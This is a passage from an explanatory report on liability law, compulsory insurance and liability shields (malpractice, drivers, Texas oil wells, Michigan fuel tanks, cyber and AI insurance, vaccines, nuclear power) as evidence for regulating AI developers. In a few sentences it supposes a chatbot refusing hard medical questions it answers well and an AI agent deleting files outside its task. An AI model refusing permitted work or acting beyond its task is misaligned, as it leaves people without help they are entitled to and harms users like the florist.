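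Black argues in the healthcare publication Relias Media that the studies disagree because earlier ones mostly looked at deaths, whereas caps increase injuries but not deaths. This is plausible, since most patients who die in hospital die of the illness that brought them there, and the effect of a small change in doctors' care would be hard to detect among those deaths.

The choice of measures can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality?*, Frakes and Jena (2016) also used measures based on official patient safety indicators, and found no decline after caps. Their data came from a national survey of hospital records, whereas Zabinski and Black's result depends on a few states that all adopted caps at about the same time, so something else may have changed in those states. But a study that finds no significant effect may have too little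 data to detect a small one.

A cap on damages for pain and suffering is also a fairly mild change, because doctors or their insurers still have to pay for other losses. If insurers charge doctors a flat premium, as in the earlier example, a lower payout may not affect how careful the doctors are.

Frakes and Jena did find that treatment seemed to improve when states began to hold doctors to a higher legal standard, though it did not seem to worsen when states lowered the standard. The improvement fits the theory of negligence, in which a developer tests more if courts demand extended testing than if they accept industry custom. Under negligence, what courts count as reasonable care may therefore matter more to an AI developer than the size of the damages.

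### Doctors whom patients cannot sue

The American military provides a stronger test because active-duty service members can't sue over treatment by military doctors on a base. They can sue over treatment at a civilian hospital, and family members treated in either place can sue.

Frakes and Gruber (2019) compared these groups in *Defensive Medicine*. They first measured how the treatment of active-duty patients differed on and off bases, then made the same comparison for other patients to remove any general difference between military and civilian hospitals. They also studied what happened when base hospitals closed and active-duty patients moved to hospitals they could sue. The data covered nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013, according to NBER's summary of their work, *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018).

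Frakes and Gruber found that patients who couldn't sue received about 5% less hospital care, measured by spending, and 22% less diagnostic testing. They found no evidence that this increased deaths or readmissions. The extra tests given to patients who could sue seem to have protected doctors more than patients. An AI developer that feared a mistaken verdict might likewise pay for paperwork that mainly protects itself.

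Military patients are unusually healthy, so skipping a test may be less dangerous for them. Military doctors are also more likely than other doctors to be salaried, so they may gain less from ordering tests. Doctors also have reasons to be careful that a company may not share, such as meeting the people they might harm. They may therefore be more like the Jena students, who often took care without any liability, than an AI company is. For these reasons, the absence of harm under military immunity is weak evidence that AI developers would stay careful under a liability shield.

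Liability may sometimes lead doctors to do less. *What are the health consequences associated with differences in medical malpractice liability laws?*, a study of shoulder fractures, cites its authors' earlier finding that older patients had more shoulder surgery in states where doctors faced less risk of a lawsuit. Those states may differ in other ways, but the direction makes sense because an operation creates a new chance of being sued, whereas an extra scan can help a doctor's defence in court.

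Negligence law does not, in theory, limit how often a careful doctor operates, but doctors can't be sure that a court will recognise their care, so operating less often can still be safer for them. A chatbot developer facing the same uncertainty might add a warning to every medical answer and stop answering the hardest questions, including some that its model answers well.

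## Statistical studies of compulsory insurance: drivers, oil wells and fuel tanks

In the worked example, compulsory insurance made a developer test more if its premium depended on its testing, but could make it test less if every developer paid the same premium. Governments have required insurance from drivers, oil companies and fuel stations for decades, so economists have been able to check which effect is larger in practice. Insurance may have made drivers somewhat less careful, but it seems to have reduced pollution from oil wells and fuel tanks.

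### Drivers

In most American states, a driver who carelessly injures someone is liable for negligence. A driver with few savings and no insurance is judgment-proof, and states usually address this by making insurance compulsory. Massachusetts did so first, in 1927. By 1975, 22 states had followed its example or gone further, and 45 had by 1997.

Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, compared road deaths in states that changed their laws between 1970 and 1998 with deaths in states that did not. Compulsory insurance cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from an average of 12.9%. But Cohen and Dehejia estimate that each one-point fall in that share led to about 2% more deaths. They attribute this to moral hazard, because a newly insured driver no longer pays for a crash out of their own savings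 and the insurer can't watch how fast they drive.

Other results in the study make this estimate less certain. Together, the two figures imply that deaths rose by about 5% when a state made insurance compulsory, but when the researchers compared deaths directly before and after these laws, they mostly found no clear change. One reason may be that the 2% estimate covers only the years from 1976, when the data on uninsured drivers begin. States that checked for insurance when people registered their cars also had fewer uninsured drivers and fewer deaths, although moral hazard should have led to more deaths. Cohen and Dehejia suggest that people who stayed uninsured drove more carefully because they were now breaking the law.

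By 1975, sixteen states also had no-fault laws. Under these laws, each driver's own insurer pays for that driver's injuries, whoever caused the crash, and people can sue the driver at fault only if their losses are serious enough. A careless driver therefore escapes part of the liability. To isolate the effect of no-fault laws, Cohen and Dehejia compared states that had them with states that required insurance but kept ordinary negligence claims.

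Cohen and Dehejia put the increase in deaths at about 6%, or 2,400 to 3,200 deaths a year nationwide. But *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), NBER's summary of the paper, gives about 10%, or 5,160 to 6,450 deaths. The discrepancy seems to start in the paper itself. Its results table gives 2.58 extra deaths a year per 100,000 people, which works out to exactly NBER's range for a population of 200 to 250 million. The text gives the smaller numbers without showing the calculation, and the published version, Cohen and Dehejia (2004), kept the 6%. If the table is right, the effect is closer to 10%.

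Either figure could be too high. When Cohen and Dehejia looked only at the few years around each law's passage, the estimated effect was less than a third as large and could have been due to chance. Earlier studies of no-fault laws disagreed. Landes (1982) found that the laws increased deaths, Zador and Lund (1986) found the opposite after repeating the analysis with more years of data, and Kochanowski and Young (1985) found no significant effect. Cummins, Phillips and Weiss (2001) again found an increase. Cohen and Dehejia object that none of these studies separated the effect of no-fault laws from that of the compulsory insurance that came with them. They also found more deaths in states that set a higher threshold for suing, as one would expect if liability makes drivers careful.

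Across 48 states from 1982 to 2006, a 1% higher minimum for drivers' insurance coverage was associated with about 0.1% more road deaths per person. This is weak evidence, since only ten of those states raised their minimums during the period.

Data on individual drivers are more convincing. Reckless people may choose to buy more insurance, which makes it hard to tell whether insurance makes people reckless. Weisburd (2015) avoided this problem by studying Israeli drivers whose employers determined their insurance. When an accident cost a driver $100 less, the chance of having one rose by 1.7 percentage points, or about 10%. But Abbring, Chiappori and Pinquet (2003) found no significant moral hazard among French drivers. On balance, insurance probably makes some drivers less careful. Like the pilots of old aircraft, they seem to respond to money even though their own lives are at risk.

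### Oil wells

An oil well that has stopped producing can pollute the land around it until someone plugs it. Plugging a well can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and if the company that owns it goes bankrupt before doing so, the well is called orphaned and the state has to pay. Orphaned wells are a simple case of the judgment-proof problem, because a small company can collect the income from a well and leave the clean-up to others.

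In 2001, Texas passed a law requiring every oil and gas company to show that it could cover such costs. The rule took effect in March 2002, but each company had to comply only when it next renewed its annual licence, in a month that the state regulator had assigned. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) could therefore compare similar companies that became subject to the rule at different times.

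Companies could meet the requirement with a cash deposit, a letter of credit from a bank or, most often, a bond, in which a firm called a surety promises to pay the state up to a fixed amount if the company does not plug its wells. According to McFarland, in *RRC Sunset Review Part III*, a company with up to ten wells needed a bond of $25,000. Unlike an ordinary insurer, a surety that pays the state then recovers the money from the company, as the insurance broker AssuredPartners explains in *What New Mexicos Plugging and Abandonment Bonding Proposal Could Mean for Operators*. A company that can repay the surety therefore still bears the loss, so there is little moral hazard. The surety loses money if it backs companies that are likely to go bankrupt, so it has good reason to check a company's finances and safety record. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports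 that bond prices depended on both.

Many small companies left the industry when the rule reached them. Boomhower's online appendix gives these exit rates for companies that were already producing before 1997:

| Size of company | Left in the year before | Left in the first year of the rule | Left in the year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | **28.3%** | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | **22.1%** | 6.6% |
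| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Companies in the smallest fifth had revenue of less than $27,000 a year, so a $25,000 bond was a large commitment for them. Production fell by about 5% among all but the largest fifth of companies once the rule applied. Renewing a licence had no measurable effect on production in other years, which suggests that the rule caused the fall.

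The environmental improvement was much larger than the loss of output. Companies leaving the industry orphaned a total of about 16 wells a month before the rule and about 3 a month afterwards. Violations of the regulator's rules per oil or gas lease fell by about 23%. Small companies committed noticeably fewer violations of water protection rules, while large companies' violations hardly changed.

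Some of the improvement came from better practices, but much of it came from a change in who ran the wells. The companies with the worst records tended to leave. Others sold leases, often in the last two months before their deadline, and most of the production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Boomhower also found that some high-cost production ended, and suggests that this production may have done more harm than good.

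The rule may also have driven out some safe companies. When Texas legislators considered easing it in 2003, supporters of the change argued that many small producers could not buy bonds at a reasonable price after the attacks of September 11, 2001, according to an analysis by the Texas House Research Organization. Those supporters wanted cheaper bonds, so they had a reason to exaggerate. But if they were right, some companies left because of a shock to the insurance market unrelated to how they ran their wells.

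The bonds also covered only a sixth of Texas's clean-up costs in 2015, according to the Pulitzer Center (2021). Landowners and campaigners quoted in Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026) say that companies put off paying to plug wells by producing or reporting the minimum amount of oil that lets them do so.

An insurance mandate for AI developers could similarly move business from start-ups to large companies. That shift helped in Texas because the large companies had better records, but it would help less with AI if the large developers released the most dangerous models. A mandate also may not change what the largest developers do if, like the large Texas companies, they can already pay as much as any insurer would, as Trout argues.

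### Fuel tanks

Until the 1980s, nearly all underground fuel tanks in the United States were made of bare steel, which rusts. Leaked fuel can reach drinking water, and cleaning up one leak can cost more than a small fuel station will ever earn. Federal rules issued in 1988 therefore required stations to have at least $1 million of cover for each leak. A station could buy private insurance or join a fund run by its state.

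Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds. A typical fund charged about $100 a year for each tank, regardless of its age or condition, and paid most of its costs from a fuel tax. An official at the federal environmental agency said states were reluctant to refuse payment even to owners who had broken the technical rules, because a refusal could delay the clean-up. Owners therefore had little financial reason to prevent leaks.

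By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund going. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so from July 1995 its stations had to buy private insurance. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2009) used this difference as a natural experiment in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, with data on about 236,000 tanks in the three states.

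Private insurers charged much more to insure dangerous tanks. In 2004, one large insurer's basic price ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. Better leak detection and better rust protection each cut the price by 10%, while a past leak added 10% to 20%. An owner with three of the oldest tanks could have saved about $5,000 a year in premiums by replacing them with the safest kind, but would have saved nothing under a state fund.

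| Stations reporting a leak each year, per 100 | 1990–1994 | 1996–2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, all stations | 6.51 | **2.56** |
| Illinois, all stations | 5.23 | 2.82 |
| Michigan, stations open throughout | 8.08 | **3.51** |
| Illinois, stations open throughout | 6.27 | 3.72 |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules required better tanks by 1998. But they fell by about 1.5 more per 100 stations in Michigan than in Illinois, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's original rate. The gap with Indiana was larger. The researchers estimate that Michigan avoided more than 3,000 leaks over eight years, saving about $400 million in clean-up costs.

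About half of the extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open. Michigan stations that operated throughout the period cut their tanks from an average of 3.6 to 3.1 and closed more of their old ones, while similar stations in the other two states kept about the same number. The other half came from stations that closed. Those in Michigan had leaked at a rate of 18 per 100 a year, compared with 10 in Illinois, though Michigan did not lose a larger share of its stations. Private insurance seems to have made the leakiest stations unprofitable while having little effect on well-run ones, whose insurance typically cost $1,000 to $3,000 a year.

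Owners might also have hidden leaks to avoid a higher premium. Yin and colleagues think this is unlikely, because failing to report a leak carried a fine of $11,000 a day and inspectors checked the ground whenever an owner removed a tank. A stronger objection is that Michigan began with more leaks and nearly twice as many old tanks per station as Illinois, so its leak rate could have fallen by more simply because owners everywhere were replacing old tanks. However, Michigan's rate also fell by a larger percentage, 61% compared with 46% in Illinois. Nine other states later closed their funds, and Yin and colleagues suggest repeating the study there.

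### What insurers could see

The Michigan study compared two kinds of insurance, while the driver study mostly compared having insurance with having none. Even so, the results fit the theory fairly well. The effect of insurance seems to have depended on whether people could already pay for the harm and whether the insurer could see how careful they were.

| Who had to be insured | Could they have paid for the harm themselves? | Could the insurer observe their care? | What seems to have happened |
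|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured drivers | Often not | Very little | Perhaps more deaths |
| Small Texas oil companies | Often not | Partly, from their safety records | Fewer violations and orphaned wells |
| Large Texas oil companies | Usually | Partly, from their safety records | Little change |
| Michigan fuel stations | Often not | Mostly, from the tank's age and design | Fewer leaks |

Drivers and small oil companies often could not pay damages, yet insurance seems to have affected them in opposite ways. One plausible reason is that insurers could observe some risks better than others. The age of a tank predicts leaks well and is easy to check, while a car insurer in the 1980s might know a customer's age and past crashes but not whether they had been drinking on a particular night. The bonds in Texas had the further advantage that the surety could ask for its money back. But four groups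 are too few to prove this explanation, and they differ in other ways.

When their malpractice premiums rose sharply in the 1970s, anaesthetists began working with insurers to study confidential claims and find out what had gone wrong. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors who adopted the resulting safety practices paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Equipment and training may have improved anyway, and there is no comparison group to show how much the insurers contributed. But the case suggests that insurers can learn which precautions work, as well as reward the ones they already know about.

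### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches, is a closer comparison for AI than fuel tank insurance is. A company's defences change from month to month, attackers adapt to them, and an insurer that relies on a yearly questionnaire may learn little about either. Businesses mostly buy this insurance voluntarily, so it is better evidence of how insurers behave than of what a mandate would do.

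Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers kept their data on attacks to themselves, could not agree on the basic precautions customers should take, and wrote policies that were hard to compare. Businesses with cyber insurance recover only 28% of their losses in the average breach. Across the economy, insurance covers between 1% and 10% of losses from cyberattacks.

Insurers can easily check whether a business uses multi-factor authentication, which asks a user for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to their phone. Insurers eventually agreed to expect it. But they often don't insist on such precautions, because when competition is strong they may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't require them. Trout and colleagues think an earlier agreement might have softened the wave of ransomware attacks that abruptly raised premiums in 2020 and 2021. That is plausible, but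 nobody has a comparison group of similar businesses whose insurers required multi-factor authentication earlier.

Insurers therefore needed to share what they knew and refuse careless customers, as well as observe how much care customers took. The law gave refusals more force in Texas and Michigan, because a company without cover could not legally operate. Compulsory insurance for AI would also give refusals more force, but it would give developers more reason to look for the least demanding insurer, which is why Trout's earlier proposal favours a single specialised insurer.

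### Insurance for AI in 2026

The market for AI insurance has so far developed without much of what worked for fuel tanks. Trout and colleagues estimate that in March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was "silent", meaning it came from older policies, such as cyber or general liability insurance, that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Many insurers had not asked customers how they used AI and had not charged them for the risk.

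Silent cover works like a flat premium. Suppose the software firm in the florist's case has an ordinary liability policy that would pay for the deleted records. Adding a confirmation step would cost the firm money without lowering its premium, just as replacing an old tank did not lower a station's fee under Michigan's state fund. If such a policy affects the firm's caution at all, it probably makes the firm less cautious.

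Insurers have started adding AI exclusions to end silent cover. They have reason to worry, since American consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits in 2025, 140% more than in 2024. An exclusion gives a large software firm a reason to build the confirmation step, because the firm would again bear the florist's loss itself. It gives a judgment-proof start-up much less reason to be careful.

Some insurers now offer policies that explicitly cover AI, though Trout and colleagues call these early and inconsistent. Demand seems strong. In one survey, more than 90% of business leaders said they needed insurance designed for generative AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. However, people often say in surveys that they would pay for things they don't end up buying, and Trout's employer sells AI insurance.

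Whether these policies make companies more careful will depend on what insurers check. Trout and colleagues want insurers to go beyond annual questionnaires and require audits, attempts to break the system's safeguards, and tests of how the agent performs on realistic tasks. Some evidence suggests that such tests could distinguish careful companies from careless ones. When researchers tried to make several companies' models reproduce copyrighted texts, the results varied widely even though the models were similarly capable. The difference seemed to come largely from their safeguards.

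Most insurers are not yet close to this. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risks adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for overseeing autonomous agents. The underwriters may have chosen better customers than average, but Trout and colleagues doubt this explains the whole gap. Requiring an audit may not help much if the auditor is poor. By some estimates, more than 500 British firms offer to check AI systems. Few if any of them are accredited by the national accreditation body.

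AI agents are also harder to insure than fuel tanks because their risk can change quickly. A fuel tank ages predictably, and an insurer can set its price accordingly. An AI agent can change overnight when its developer updates the model or its owner gives it new powers. Trout and colleagues note that the length of task that agents can complete alone has been doubling roughly every four months, so a premium based on last year's test may have little to do with this year's risk. They suggest monitoring agents throughout the year and charging partly by how much a customer uses them. Usage-based premiums would also affect activity levels, because a business that ran twice as many agents would pay more for insurance even if it supervised each of them carefully.

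Another difficulty is that the same fault can reach thousands of customers at once. Three developers supply the models for more than 80% of business deployments. Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers not to cover losses caused by a failure of the underlying model, at least for now. If the software firm's policy had this exclusion and the model's behaviour caused the florist's loss, the firm would have to pay or try to recover the money from the developer. That could push the firm to demand better terms or a safer model. But it would leave the firm uninsured against a fault it might not be able to fix, and the insurer would need detailed logs to work out who was responsible.

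Cover is also small compared with the worst possible losses. Trout and colleagues think that businesses could buy billions of dollars of explicit AI cover by 2030, if insurers cooperate. That would be enough for wrongful death claims over chatbots, which they think could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars each, but it might not be enough for disasters. They expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes costing less than about $50 billion and almost none above that. By their figures, the September 11 attacks cost the United States about $150 billion in today's money, and the COVID-19 pandemic about $20 trillion.

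An insurer that will pay at most $50 billion can reward precautions that make disasters less likely, but it has no reason to reward precautions that only make the largest disasters less severe.

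## Vaccines: what followed when makers were shielded from most lawsuits

A government can also compensate victims itself and shield companies from most lawsuits. The United States did this for childhood vaccines in 1986, after lawsuits had helped drive several makers out of the business. Its no-fault fund pays people injured by a vaccine without requiring them to prove carelessness or a defect.

### The lawsuits

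In principle, vaccine makers faced little risk of liability. The National Research Council's *Vaccine Supply and Innovation* (1985) explains that a maker was strictly liable for a defective vaccine, such as a contaminated batch. But a properly made vaccine with a proper warning was not defective just because it injured a few people. The law called such products "unavoidably unsafe". The standard example was the rabies vaccine, which often had serious side effects but prevented a dreadful death.

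Two rulings in the 1970s made this protection less reliable. In the first, a girl in Texas developed polio after a public clinic gave her a polio vaccine. The maker, Wyeth, had described the risk in the vaccine's leaflet and had no part in running the clinic, but the court held it liable because the warning had not reached her parents. In the second, a mother caught polio, apparently from her vaccinated child, and the court held another maker liable even though the child's paediatrician had received the leaflet. The National Research Council remarked that a sceptical reader might think the real rule was that makers paid for all the harm their vaccines did.

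The largest wave of lawsuits concerned DTP, a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Television programmes about children supposedly injured by the vaccine alarmed many parents. Between 1980 and 1984, lawsuits against three makers rose from 4 to 73, and the average claim rose from $10.8 million to $46.5 million, according to figures cited in *What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry?* (Kim, Demir and colleagues, 2023). By 1986, two companies still made DTP for the American market, and polio vaccine and the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine had one maker each. Companies also left because production costs were rising and the market was small. But one remaining DTP maker put its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales, according to a Supreme Court opinion that Siri, a lawyer critical of the shield, quoted in Senate testimony.

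Prices give a fairly clear measure of what the lawsuits cost. The economist Richard Manning compared the price of DTP with that of DT, a similar vaccine without the whooping cough component (described in Philipson, Sun and Goldman, 2009, *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA*). In 1975, a dose of DTP cost 76 cents and a dose of DT 74 cents. By 1986 the gap was $14.58, or nearly 96% of the price of DTP. The whooping cough component cost almost nothing to make, so Manning treated the gap as the cost of liability.

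Manning also estimated that by 1985 the change in liability had left about a million fewer children properly immunised with the DTP and polio vaccines. Some parents may have been frightened by the television programmes rather than put off by the price, and the two effects are hard to separate because the same publicity encouraged the lawsuits that raised the price. Even if the true number is much lower, the harm was large, and the people it hurt could not sue over it, just as people hurt by a chatbot's refusals cannot.

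### How the fund works

The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act became law in 1986, and its compensation fund opened in October 1988. A tax on each dose pays for it. At first the tax reflected the expected cost of injuries, so it was $4.56 for DTP and 6 cents for DT. In the late 1990s, Congress replaced these rates with 75 cents for each disease a dose protects against. Like the flat fee that fuel stations paid to Michigan's state fund, the new tax is no lower for a company that develops a safer vaccine.

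Suppose a woman has a flu vaccination and can barely lift her arm for months afterwards. KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), an overview from a health policy research organisation, explains how she could seek compensation. She would file a petition against the government in the Court of Federal Claims, where a judge-like official called a special master would decide it. An official table lists 14 injuries for 16 types of vaccine and how soon after vaccination each must begin. Shoulder injuries are on the table, so if hers began in time, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. If her injury were not on the table, she could still recover money from the compensation fund, but she would have to show that the vaccine more likely than not caused it.

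The fund covers successful petitioners' medical costs and lost earnings, and pays up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, a limit that has not changed since the fund opened. It usually pays a petitioner's lawyer even if the petition fails.

She can't sue the maker for more than $1,000 until she has been through this process. Afterwards she may reject the result and sue in an ordinary court, but only on certain kinds of claim. She could argue that the company had contaminated the batch, but not merely that it had failed to warn her directly, which was the basis of the Texas polio ruling.

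The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act protects makers against claims over side effects that were "unavoidable" in a properly made vaccine with proper warnings. For years it was unclear whether an injured person could still argue that the company should have designed a safer vaccine. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the family of a girl who had seizures after a DTP vaccination argued that a side effect is avoidable if a safer design exists. The Supreme Court ruled six to two that the Act bars all such design claims. The Court left vaccine design to the FDA, much as it had done for the most strictly reviewed medical devices. Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that nobody would then make companies keep their designs up to date.

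### The fund's record and the fight over it

HRSA, the agency that runs the fund, reports in *Data & Statistics* (2026) that people had filed 30,096 petitions by 1 August 2026. Of these, 13,310 had received compensation and 13,360 had been dismissed. The fund had paid out about $5.6 billion. HRSA also says that about one person received compensation for every million doses distributed between 2006 and 2024, but its own figures, 11,050 people and 5.65 billion doses, give about two. About 60% of the compensation comes from settlements in which the government has not accepted that the vaccine caused the injury.

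The fund is much cheaper than the courts were. Manning estimated that makers had spent $7 to $22 on legal and administrative costs for each dollar that reached an injured person. Over its lifetime, the fund has paid lawyers about 13 cents for each dollar it paid to petitioners, not counting the government's own costs. That figure was about 45 cents in the 2025 financial year, partly because awards have shrunk. Cases take two to three years on average, and the law allows only eight special masters to hear them.

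Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, promised in July 2025 to overhaul the fund. Claims Journal's *RFK Jr. Vows Overhaul of Lawsuit-Sparing Vaccine Injury Program* (2025) reports that the administration wants to give people more than the current three years to file. It also quotes the vaccine expert Paul Offit, who fears that Kennedy will make it easier to bring bogus lawsuits and so drive companies out of the business again.

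Changes to medical advice could also weaken the shield, as the Congressional Research Service's *CDC’s Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule* (2026) explains. The Act provides for adding vaccines to its table if the government recommends them for "routine administration" to children. In January 2026, the government stopped recommending six vaccines for every child. A court suspended the new schedule in March, and the government appealed in April. If the schedule took effect and Kennedy then removed the flu vaccine from the table, people could sue its makers directly, though the Act doesn't clearly let a health secretary remove a vaccine. Only Congress can repeal the tax, so a company might have to keep paying it after losing the protection.

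Other proposals would expand what the fund covers. In March 2026, lawyers for petitioners asked Kennedy to add injuries to the fund's table and threatened to sue if he refused. *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program*, a defence of the fund by the American Action Forum, a think tank, says the request would expand the table to more than 300 conditions. KFF reports a fear that the fund could run out of money if the table included a condition as common as autism, which research has not linked to vaccines. In October 2026, Reuters reported a further initiative by Kennedy (Aboulenein, *Health Secretary Kennedy launches push on vaccine injuries*).

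COVID-19 vaccines come under a separate emergency programme, which protects makers from lawsuits even more broadly but gives injured people much less help. By June 2026 the programme had decided 8,004 claims and found 149 eligible, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). A month later, the government was preparing a table of presumed COVID-19 vaccine injuries, Fierce Pharma reported in *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table*. The two programmes show that injured people can get quite different amounts of help when makers are protected from lawsuits.

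### Did vaccines become less safe?

Critics such as the Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative think tank, argue that the Act removed companies' economic motive to make vaccines safe. Philipson and colleagues reply that this motive matters only if it would make a company do more than the regulator already requires. The developer from the worked example shows how the argument works:

| What a regulator requires | Testing under strict liability | Testing under a full shield | Expected harm under the shield |
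|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Extended | None | $40m |
| Standard testing | Extended | Standard | $20m |
| Extended testing | Extended | **Extended** | **$2m** |

In the last row, the shield saves the developer $2 million and leaves its testing unchanged. Philipson and colleagues think vaccine makers were in this position, because drug companies seldom run more trials than the FDA requires. They accept that liability could still improve safety where the FDA enforces its rules badly.

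Their model also assumes that the people who buy the product are the ones it might injure. Because the FDA tells buyers about the risks, they can decide how much to use, and a price that includes liability discourages them unnecessarily. This assumption fails when the product injures people who didn't buy it, like the florist. Even if a regulator required extended testing, a developer shielded from lawsuits would release the third model in the earlier example, which does society more harm than good. With vaccines, extra use is mostly a benefit, since each vaccinated child also protects others.

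Prices moved in line with the argument. Adjusted for inflation and excluding the tax, the price of DTP fell by 34% between 1988 and 1995. The prices of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccines, which had also carried a high legal risk, fell by 22% to 31%. Prices stayed level or rose for two vaccines with little legal risk.

The evidence on safety is much weaker. Philipson and colleagues used VAERS, a national system that collects reports of health problems after vaccination without checking whether the vaccine caused them. For each vaccine, they divided the reports from 1990 to 2006 by the number of children of the recommended age. Five vaccines from before the fund opened averaged 15.4 reports per 100,000 children, and eight later ones averaged 9.3. The difference could have been due to chance.

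Dividing reports by the number of children instead of doses makes a vaccine look safe if few children receive it. DTP comes out with half as many reports per child as DTaP, the safer vaccine that replaced it in the 1990s. This is probably because the researchers seem to have counted every young child up to 2006, even though most were getting DTaP by then. Their list of rotavirus vaccines also starts in 2006, so it omits one that its maker withdrew in 1999 because it could cause a dangerous bowel blockage in babies.

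DeLong (2017), in *Is "Delitigation" Associated with a Change in Product Safety?*, reached the opposite conclusion, finding that vaccines licensed after the Act had a significantly higher rate of adverse events than those licensed when people could still sue. DeLong used a statistical method that separates the part of this difference explained by measured characteristics from the part that is not, and attributed the difference to the change in the law. But the unexplained part can include the effects of anything the researcher did not measure.

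Reporting habits are an obvious possible explanation. The Act that created the shield also created VAERS and new rules on reporting adverse events, as Rizek (2025) notes in *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)*. VAERS has collected reports only since 1990, so it has no figures from the years when makers faced ordinary lawsuits. Researchers can use it to compare older and newer vaccines, but only under the new system. Doctors had already known the older vaccines' side effects for years, and they were probably more likely to report a fever after an unfamiliar vaccine than after a familiar one. That would make newer vaccines look more dangerous even if they were equally safe.

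DeLong's result is therefore poor evidence that the shield made vaccines less safe, and Philipson and colleagues' result is not much better evidence that it didn't. Both studies compare vaccines for different diseases, and those vaccines have different side effects regardless of the law. A better test would follow children who received each vaccine and compare them with similar children who didn't.

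### New vaccines after 1986

Supporters of the shield also hoped it would keep companies investing. *Health Policy and Technological Change* (Finkelstein, 2003) found that the number of new clinical trials rose 2.5-fold for vaccines affected by three policies, compared with other vaccines. One policy was the compensation fund. The other two enlarged the market. In 1991, the hepatitis B vaccine was recommended for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, was set to cover flu vaccinations. The estimate combines all three policies, so it doesn't isolate the shield's effect. The paper found no increase in earlier-stage research, measured by animal trials and patents, which suggests that companies mostly brought existing ideas to market.

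Using data from 1980 to 1995, Kim and colleagues separated the effect of the shield from the effects of two expansions of Medicare coverage. Both increased production, but the effect of Medicare was three to six times as large. Only the Medicare expansions appeared to increase development, measured by clinical trials. For vaccines with a single maker, however, the shield did seem to encourage some investment.

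This probably understates the shield's effect on new vaccines. Only four vaccines counted as shielded, and the study compared them with others whose future versions might also gain protection. Since 1993, the law has allowed the fund to cover new vaccines quickly once the government recommends them and Congress taxes them. Vaccine development can also take more than 15 years, so some projects that began after the Act would not have reached clinical trials by 1995. Even so, the results suggest that a guaranteed buyer encourages innovation more than a liability shield does.

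Investors may have valued the shield more than these figures imply. *Can 'delitigation' transform an industry?* (DeLong, 2018) found that the stock market responded more favourably to new vaccine licences after the Act than before. But it also responded more favourably when vaccine makers licensed other drugs, which the Act did not protect, so something else about these companies may have changed.

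### Whether AI could have a similar bargain

The vaccine shield relied on the FDA, instead of lawsuits, to make manufacturers careful. The United States has no such regulator for general-purpose AI, so an outright shield would put developers in the first row of the table, where they do no extra testing. A shield conditional on safety requirements, as some American bills propose, could put them in a row further down, but only if the requirements go beyond what developers already do.

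The fund also needed a list of injuries. Such a list is possible for vaccines because millions of people receive the same product at a recorded time, and doctors know roughly what can go wrong and how soon. A few kinds of AI accident might also suit a list. If an agent's logs showed that it had deleted files outside its task, a fund could pay the florist without asking who was careless. An entry for suicides to which a chatbot contributed would be much harder to write, because a person's distress has many causes. Nobody could write an entry for a kind of accident that no one has foreseen.

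Of these conditions, AI comes closest to meeting the need for something to tax. Developers that run models on their own servers already measure how much each customer uses, so a government could charge a small tax per use. It couldn't easily do this for models that people download and run privately. The vaccine fund also held only $4.66 billion in September 2025, less than a tenth of the cost of the largest AI catastrophe that Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to cover.

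Congress was responding to an emergency in 1986. Vaccine makers were leaving the market, and a single company supplied the country's polio vaccine. AI developers are not leaving the market in the same way. If lawsuits led them to start refusing a particular use, such as advice on medicines, the argument for copying the vaccine fund would be stronger for that use than for AI as a whole.

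## Nuclear power: capped liability with compulsory insurance

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power nearly thirty years before it shielded vaccine makers. Utilities were reluctant to build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers had no accident record to use in setting prices. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 kept reactor operators liable for harm to the public, but capped their liability and required them to carry insurance. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026), private insurers originally covered the first $50 million to $65 million, and the government promised to pay beyond that. Today, nuclear companies share most of the cost beyond what private insurance covers.

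### Who pays after an accident

The money for compensation now comes in layers. The current figures are in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

| Layer | Who pays | Most it can provide |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500m |
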